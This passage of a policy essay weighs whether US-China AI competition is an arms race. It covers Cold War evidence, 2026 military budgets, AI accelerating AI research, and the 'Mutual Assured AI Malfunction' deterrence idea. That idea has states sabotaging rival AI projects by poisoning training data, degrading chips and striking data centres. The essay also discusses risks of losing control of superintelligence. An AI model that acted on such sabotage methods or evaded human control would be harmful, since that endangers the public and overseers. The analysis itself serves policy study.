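Supporters of racing often argue that American restraint during the Cold War did not bring Soviet restraint. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) held that the Soviet build-up did not follow the American one. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who took power in 1964, Soviet military spending grew by about 4% a year, roughly as fast as the economy, although American spending fell for much of that time. Gray thought the two sides could barely react closely to each other. The Soviet economy ran on five-year plans, and a major weapon took about ten years to develop, so each side would have had to respond to weapons that did not yet exist. American programmes also had domestic causes. For example, the planned number of MX missiles, 200, was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator.

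If Gray is right that the Soviet Union, country B, does not react to American arms, its coefficient *l* in Richardson's equations is zero. B's arms then settle at *h*/*b*, which depends only on its own grievances and costs, so American restraint lowers only American arms. But *kl* is then also zero, so the two countries can't keep escalating in response to each other. Gray's evidence therefore supports racing but weakens the argument that each gain prompts another.

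*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Payne, 2021) brought this case up to date. Payne's co-author David Trachtenberg, like him a former Pentagon official, quoted Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Their main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences. American supporters expected the treaty to remove the Soviet motive for building more missiles, but the largest growth in Soviet offensive forces came afterwards. The Soviet general Nikolai Detinov said the treaty had freed money for a new generation of missiles with several warheads each.

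This is good evidence against the hope that restraint in one weapon automatically spreads to others. It is weaker evidence that the Soviet Union ignored real restraint, because the United States was adding multiple warheads to its own missiles at the time. Michaela Dodge, the study's third author, gives another example. The American limit on strategic warheads fell from about 6,000 in 1991 to 1,550, and Russia still modernised its arsenal once it could afford to. But the treaties that set those limits also bound Russia, so they do not show one side disarming alone.

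The study disputes the claim that the United States drives the race, which is narrower than the claim that the two sides react to each other. Thomas Mahnken, who praised the study at the same event, said that American decisions had clearly influenced Soviet ones and vice versa. Trachtenberg and Dodge also credit President Reagan's build-up with helping to bring about the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, which it could not have done if Soviet leaders had ignored American arms. Denying that the United States drives the race while crediting the build-up is consistent only if the rival gives way to strength and takes advantage of weakness, as the deterrence model predicts. Gray was more cautious, admitting that there was almost no direct evidence of Soviet motives and that both he and his opponents were mostly inferring them from the weapons.

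His reasons for expecting little reaction do not carry over well to AI, where development takes months. Arbel and Tokson write that OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. They add that Chinese companies have trained models on the answers of American ones, in one case through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If China's progress depends partly on copying, the first premise is only partly true, because slowing American development would also slow China's somewhat. The White House seems to agree about the copying, since *America's AI Action Plan* aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". It proposes to tighten export controls and continue developing AI. An American pause would not stop China's progress, because China also has its own researchers and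 a great deal of electricity.

### When both sides fear falling behind

Any country can make the same argument for racing. Hegseth said at SpaceX that America had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". Gao accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI". Both may be sincere. A Chinese general who reads Hegseth's memorandum will find good evidence that the United States will build regardless and means to dominate. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one in this way, because each side's investment convinces the other that the threat is real. Even Gray, who saw the Soviet Union as incurably hostile, wrote that it had learned at first hand "what apparent weakness can cost".

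One argument for racing is that the two sides are not morally equal. Hegseth contrasted free societies with "malign regimes" that would use technology for "control and coercion", and Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Many people in democracies would, with good reason, find an American lead less alarming than a Chinese one. But this is an argument about who should win. An American build-up will still provoke a repressive government if that government is frightened.

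The better reply is that no government can be sure of its rival's motives, and holding back while the rival races is worse than racing while the rival holds back. In the trust game, A loses nothing if neither side races, 1 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 10 if only B races. A would rather hold back if B does, but if A thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will race, A does better on average by racing. A government can therefore reasonably decide to race even if it believes that its rival is probably just afraid.

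The rival can make the same calculation, and each will take the other's decision as proof that it was right to worry. The threshold of one in eight also depends on a mutual race being much less bad than defeat. If each side lost 9 instead of 3 in a mutual race, because the AI they rushed into service was dangerous to everyone, A should race only if it thought B more likely than not to race.

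## The case that this is not an arms race

Some analysts deny that the powers are in an AI arms race and think it does harm to say they are. In 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that America was potentially "losing the AI arms race". Shortly afterwards, Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* recommended a mix of competition and cooperation with China. Paul Scharre of CNAS made a more detailed case in 2021, based on a test that can be repeated with newer figures.

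### How fast spending has to grow

Scharre took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires at least two countries of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Their rivalry must cause this growth, rather than pressures at home. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 or 25%. At 25% a year, a budget doubles in about three years.

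Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, but he thought they were spending far too little on military AI to be in an arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that in a single year would have increased its total budget by only about 0.7%.

He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its civilian uses may matter more to national power than its military ones. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. A country could fall behind in the same way today even if its rival built no AI weapons. Most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, so Scharre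 thought counting it would only weaken the case for calling this an arms race.

Wallace's test measures only money, so it could miss an arms race. British naval spending fell in the years around the launch of the *Dreadnought*, when the race with Germany was becoming much more intense. Governments can also pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that in its budget request for 2027, the Pentagon asked for extra money for drones and AI while proposing to reduce or end funding for its Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. A race funded this way might barely show in total spending. Scharre acknowledged that some scholars' definitions have no clear numerical threshold, and Huntington's is one of these.

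### The figures in 2026

American spending plans have grown a great deal since Scharre wrote. The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomy their own budget line in its request for fiscal 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The line totaled $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones.

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 came to $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software to coordinate them, would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. MeriTalk reports another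 $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years.

Most of this money depended on a separate $350 billion bill that Congress seems unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November 2026 that it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's own bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, a small part of what the Pentagon wanted but 13 times what the group had in 2026.

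| US fiscal year | Military AI and autonomy | Total defence budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, estimate | $5 billion (research and development) | over $700 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026, request | $13.4 billion (AI and autonomy) | $1.01 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2027, request | $102.5 billion (next-generation technology and autonomy) | $1.5 trillion | 6.8% |
| 2027, Senate bill | $6.2 billion (drones and counter-drones) | nearly $1.1 trillion | 0.6% |

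The rows count different things, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. The Senate figure, for instance, leaves out AI used for intelligence or command.

If Congress had granted the full request, American spending would have grown much faster than Wallace's threshold, but it is likely to grant far less. The request was for a 42% rise to $1.5 trillion, which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion. A budget of $1.1 trillion would therefore be about 4% larger before inflation. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expects a total closer to $1 trillion, which would be a cut (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Even under the Senate's bill, defence would take 3.22% of national output, which the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes as substantially less than the Cold War average.

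Spending on AI alone looks more like a race, since it rose from $5 billion to $13.4 billion in six years, or about 18% a year before inflation. But part of that increase comes from the broader definition, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly when it starts from very little.

Wallace's test also needs figures from the other side, but neither China nor Russia publishes its military AI spending. China's official defence budget has recently grown by about 7% a year, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Russia's has risen much more steeply, but Russia is at war, so the increase is not a peacetime build-up.

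It is also unclear how much of the American increase is a response to rivals. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 request, justified the spending on drones by pointing to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers (DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026)). An army with no particular rival could draw the same lesson. The budget is partly a reaction to foreign powers and partly ordinary domestic politics. The Senate committee cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it also added $360 million for more Chinooks, one of the helicopters the Pentagon had wanted to cut back.

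Civilian investment is far larger than any of these military sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. That is more than six times the $102.5 billion request and about a hundred times the Senate's figure for drones. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI at about 1% of the American defence budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organisation puts the technology to better use.

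On the available figures, the United States and China do not meet Wallace's test. The United States would have met its half if Congress had approved what the Pentagon requested, so the result is much closer than it was in 2021.

### Several contests instead of one

Another objection is that there is no single race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation describe five. The first four are contests to invent the best AI, to use it in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety, and Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid it. They think America may be narrowly ahead in the first race and is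 in a much weaker position in the others.

These contests differ in how likely they are to escalate. Spreading AI through the economy can be an absolute goal, because a factory in Ohio that uses AI well is just as productive if a factory in Shenzhen does the same. Supplying the world with AI is a relative goal, because a larger share for one country leaves less for the other. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology and losing if 80% used Chinese technology. Military use is also relative, because a weapon's value depends on what the other side has.

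Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article. He argued that a lead in one part of AI does not automatically bring a lead in the others, so the United States and China might each end up ahead in different parts. He calls this "asymmetric" bipolarity. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, which gives the United States an advantage in the most advanced models. China could lead in cheaper models for the rest of the world, and in robots, factories and vehicles.

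Research on China's aims supports this view. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in March 2026, finds that Chinese developers are competing mostly on efficiency, adoption, and building AI into physical machines. A month later, Chan told a US House committee that artificial general intelligence is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

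The most hopeful argument against the arms race label is that each country mainly wants to lead where it is already strong, which would make their goals compatible. There are reasons to doubt this. Chan attributes China's choices partly to constraints on its industry, and if China is economising because it lacks chips, it may change course when it gets them. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching artificial general intelligence. American Affairs, which also finds that China measures success differently, considers Beijing's wish for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute".

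Different civilian aims may not reassure generals either. Drones are physical machines, so a country that excels at putting cheap AI into machines could worry an opponent at least as much as one with a better chatbot. American planners who read Chan's work might reasonably conclude that they should build more drones.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson attack the idea of a race more directly. They argue that officials speak as if one country will build a powerful system and then enjoy its influence for decades, but that military technology has seldom worked this way, because rivals copy it and the lead shrinks. A lasting victory, they argue, would require conquering the other country, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it permanently, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. They think officials who have this in mind should say so and let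 the public debate it.

Arbel and Tokson find the economic case for racing weaker still. AI products have few network effects: a chatbot doesn't become much more useful when more people use it, so customers can switch whenever a cheaper or better model appears. They admit strong arguments exist on both sides about whether any company can keep a lasting advantage. They also think an American lead is worth having, but no more so than a lead in other industries, where governments still weigh the benefits of regulation against its costs.

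Their main concern is safety. They expect that without a race policy, companies would take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued. A race either pressures companies to hurry or gives them "a convenient alibi" for doing what they already wanted to do. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, for example, argued that it would help America beat China. Arbel and Tokson also fear that commanders will hand too many decisions to AI because it is faster, and that a country that thinks its rival is about to acquire a superweapon may attack first. They grant that superintelligence could bring enormous advantages, but they think building it before anyone knows how to align it would be reckless.

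They also argue that talk of a race is a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Once each side's investment has alarmed the other, the rivalry sustains itself, whatever either side originally wanted.

Much of this case overlaps with the argument that the race will escalate, since military AI has no fixed end in either. Arbel and Tokson reject the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but an arms race in Huntington's sense doesn't need one.

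Scharre similarly fears that each side would automate more to keep up, until battles moved too fast for commanders to control and wars became harder to stop. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this competition to predators and prey both evolving to run faster, with neither gaining on the other. Biologists call that an arms race, and Scharre accepts that the military version resembles one in this broader sense. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, has no objection to the word and sees "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and the other between superpowers.

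The dispute is therefore partly about terms, but the terms affect which remedies seem sensible. If the danger were runaway spending, governments could agree to limit their budgets. Scharre thinks the danger is untested weapons and wars that move too fast, so he recommends better testing, more openness about how each country tests, and firm human control over combat.

### Whether different words would change anything

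Scharre also advised governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because such claims encourage rivals to cut corners. *Killer Apps*, his 2019 article for CNAS, had warned that the idea of a race creates new risks. This advice can work only if such claims affect what governments do.

There is some evidence that beliefs about AI can drive escalation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how ideas about artificial general intelligence spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Many came to believe that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These beliefs, combined with the existing rivalry with China, led to a policy of slowing China down by restricting its access to chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes American technology controls and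 China's escalatory response as a "snowball effect".

In this account, China was responding to the restrictions. Talk of a race mattered because it helped change American policy, but describing the same restrictions more tactfully would probably have made little difference in Beijing. Arbel and Tokson's best example of catching up, DeepSeek's response to o1, also involves a capability rather than rhetoric. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but the model's performance showed competitors that the approach was worth copying. DeepSeek would have had the same reason to copy it if no American official had mentioned a race.

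A government can also call AI a race without consistently acting as if it were one. The Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race" in July 2025, but in December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the second most powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia. Others object to the arms race framing but still see a competition. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy says it is a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons, but it still describes a contest between industrial powers and suggests that China wants to slow everyone else down while it catches up. Kahl and Mitre reject the idea of a single race, but they describe four separate races that they want America to win.

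Developers also cut corners for reasons other than fear of a rival. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline, a pressure that better language about China would not have relieved.

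In Richardson's equations, hostile talk can make a stable build-up grow without limit if it makes each side react more strongly to the other's arms, but not if it only adds to each side's grievance. In the earlier example, each country had a drag of 0.6 and a reaction of 0.55, so the build-up levelled off. If talk of a race raised both reactions to 0.65, the build-up would grow without limit, even though neither country's weapons had become any more dangerous.

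Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of a race makes governments react more strongly to each other, because each sees a threat in investments it might otherwise have ignored. This is plausible for a new data centre, which can look like a business or a threat depending on what the observer already believes, but less so for armed drones, which look threatening whatever anyone calls them. Dropping talk of a race might therefore calm reactions to civilian AI, provided governments also avoided giving each other better reasons to worry.

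## The case that the race has an end point: a decisive lead

Some people who favour racing think, contrary to Arbel and Tokson, that military AI has a finish line. They expect one country's AI to become good enough to improve itself, which would put that country so far ahead that no rival could catch up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that brings "complete world domination".

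Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the idea's present influence to 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Amodei, who by 2026 was asking the industry to slow down, hoped in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage in this way.

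Mateusz notes that the case for racing to a decisive lead combines four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon, and that trying is its best option even after China reacts. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted.

### From a lead of months to a lead of years

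The route to dominance starts when AI takes over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner could run 10,000 copies around the clock. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

Suppose country A is four months ahead of country B when A's AI takes over the research and makes progress ten times faster. B reaches the same point four months later. By then A has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace, so a small gap in capability has become a large one.

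B's research now speeds up tenfold too, so B is still only four months behind on the calendar. B's AI will be able to do whatever A's can do four months later, unless A uses its advantage to stop it. The gap in capability widens further if progress keeps accelerating, but B catches up if progress slows as the easy improvements run out. Arbel and Tokson expect it to slow, because returns usually diminish as a technology matures and because chips, factories and electricity will limit what software can do.

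A large gap in capability must then bring military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of it. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could overpower its rivals in most ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that might wreck a rival's infrastructure all at once, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those weapons, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a working missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly end the race, because a rival that can still threaten nuclear retaliation can refuse to submit and continue its own research.

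Even a very large advantage may not let one country control another. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller to begin with.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The first step may already have begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

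Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what the researchers found most informative, because the information could help other AI developers. Anthropic evidently doesn't think its lead is safe from copying if it expects competitors to learn so much from a few pages.

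Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up. Cotra roughly estimates that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally.

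Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR gives AI too much of the credit. In the model Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if only labour increases, but just twice as much if computing power doubles too. Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power, and after allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

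A company can copy an AI that does research in moments, but adding chips requires building factories and power stations. If research needs many more chips as it speeds up, self-improvement will be slower than the tenfold example assumes. But the country with the most chips will have an advantage that its rivals cannot copy from a research paper.

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its predictions sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They take METR's figures to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less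 than a 4% chance by November. The error is a reason to doubt the precision of their models, although they had expected too little progress, not too much.

### Why an end point could lead to an attack

A country that is behind can try again next year if the race has no end, but if the race ends in permanent dominance, the country has to act before its rival wins. Suppose it would lose 100 points of welfare if its rival won, and that attacking the rival's data centres would prevent this but lose it 20 points, including the harm from retaliation. It does better by attacking if it thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of winning. If it would lose only 10 points by falling behind, an attack would never be worthwhile.

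The leader might attack as well. Mateusz points out that even a country that expects to win could strike to remove the remaining chance of losing. So the belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage is dangerous whichever side holds it.

Fear of a rival's rise has led people to consider preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so such fear doesn't always lead to war. But a rival close to a decisive advantage in AI would be much more alarming, because the Soviet Union and China were building weapons that the United States already had.

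An end point could also make governments more willing to take safety risks. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who saw defeat as the alternative would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level.

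### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack could prevent the race from reaching its end. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, countries don't try to gain a decisive lead because they expect their rivals to sabotage any project that would produce one.

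The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Hackers or insiders could then quietly damage its training data or make its chips fail more often, on the model of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

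Hendrycks and his co-authors think that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because data centres are vulnerable. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary commercial services by mistake.

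In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. MAIM instead requires a government to decide when a project has become too dangerous and to attack it before it has harmed anyone.

That moment may be impossible to identify. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, notes that even self-improvement is gradual. A country could increase its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

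Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell when AI research has crossed a threshold. Its safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a stock market filing in the autumn of 2026, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's reviewers had access to private data, whereas a foreign intelligence service would usually know less and have more reason to assume the worst. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving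 rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so detection may get harder.

Delaney sets out supporters' two replies. The first is that an unclear line can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are more careful than they would be if they knew no NATO country would do it. The second is that a government can show where its line is by starting with small attacks.

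The second reply works only if the victim knows that someone has attacked it and why. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage. But a team that blames its own software for a failed run will fix the software and continue, so well-hidden sabotage is less likely to serve as a warning.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. This is awkward for a government, because weak security also makes its models easier to steal.

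The three powers are not equally exposed to sabotage. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China, so a saboteur might have fewer American targets. Delaney thinks Russia may have the strongest motive for sabotage because it has little chance of competing in AI by other means.

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described. These numbers are guesses, but they are useful because they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step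 is likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage before they let a rival's lead become insurmountable. They may be right about the threats, which would be dangerous even if they failed to stop the race.

### How long leads last

This argument assumes that one country can stay ahead long enough to use its lead. So far, leads in AI have been short. In the best-known example, DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's o1 with its own model, R1. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to reason would make it more capable, and o1 confirmed it. Arbel and Tokson argue that this moved the contest from computing power, where the United States was stronger, to algorithms, where Chinese researchers could innovate too.

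Competitors also copy models through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used the fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

For much of 2026, China seemed to be catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October.

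By December the measured gap between American and Chinese models had widened. On an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reported these figures in 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Part of the change came from a revision of the test in late October, when Artificial Analysis added more software engineering, scientific research and difficult reasoning. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth on the old version fell sharply on the new one. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because it measures whether a model can do long and difficult work. If so, the gap was probably already wider than the earlier figures suggested.

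There are also signs that Chinese models may fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, and links this to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. 祁 adds self-improvement as a possible cause. A nine-month gap would be more than twice as long as the one between o1 and R1, though still short compared with the gaps for most weapons.

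Past leads may also be a poor guide to self-improving AI. DeepSeek could learn from o1 because OpenAI had released it. A company that used its best model only for its own research could keep it private. Competitors couldn't distil the model and might not know what it could do, so they would have to steal it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need enough chips to run as many copies as the Americans.

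Rivals have struggled for decades to copy some technologies. Arbel and Tokson accept that the strongest examples against their view are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice, which spies can't get from stolen documents. AI software spreads much more easily, through papers, public services and researchers who change jobs. But AI runs on chips made by that same lithography, so a country that loses its software lead within months can still keep its hardware lead for years.

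The United States once had a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, the monopoly did not stop the Soviet bomb programme or deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin. The United States would probably have had to fight the kind of war that Russell proposed to keep its monopoly.

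In the earlier example, A's AI got 40 months ahead, nearly as long as the nuclear monopoly lasted. But A had only four calendar months before B could do the same things. A government in that position would have to decide to dominate its rival, prepare and succeed within those four months. Better AI could help with the planning, but presidents and generals would still have to trust advice they had no time to test.

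### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Any attempt to dominate China or Russia would also have to overcome their nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make this possible. An attacker could not rehearse a strike on these weapons under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their controls off networks and find other ways to deliver them. For similar reasons, Fearon doubts that AI could provide a perfect defence against missiles.

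Destroying most of a country's launchers isn't enough, because a single survivor could destroy a city. Suppose the country has 200 launchers, and AI gives an attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is only 13%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.97% chance against each.

This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently, but one flaw in a shared command system could disable them all. An attacker's best hope would be to find such a flaw, though it would be hard to exploit if the controls were offline. Attackers might instead use swarms of tiny drones to block the launchers, but Delaney expects that dozens of warheads could survive.

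A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, rivals to fail to copy or sabotage it, and the leader to disarm them almost perfectly at the first attempt. The evidence from 2026 makes such rapid improvement more likely than it seemed a year earlier, but it does much less to show that the leader could disarm its rivals that way. Nobody can rule out a method of doing so that only a superintelligence would think of.

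A government might act on the fear of losing its deterrent even if the danger was imaginary. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. A fearful government could respond without attacking its rival's data centres, by building more launchers, hiding them better or giving commanders more freedom to fire them. Each of these steps would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but would also give the rival a new reason to arm.

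## The case that holding back can serve each side's own interest

A country that wins a decisive lead in AI might lose control of what it builds. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger that country as much as its rivals, so even a selfish government has a reason to hold back. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing the race. Several researchers have tried to analyze this tradeoff with game theory.

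### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model, which later ones build on, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

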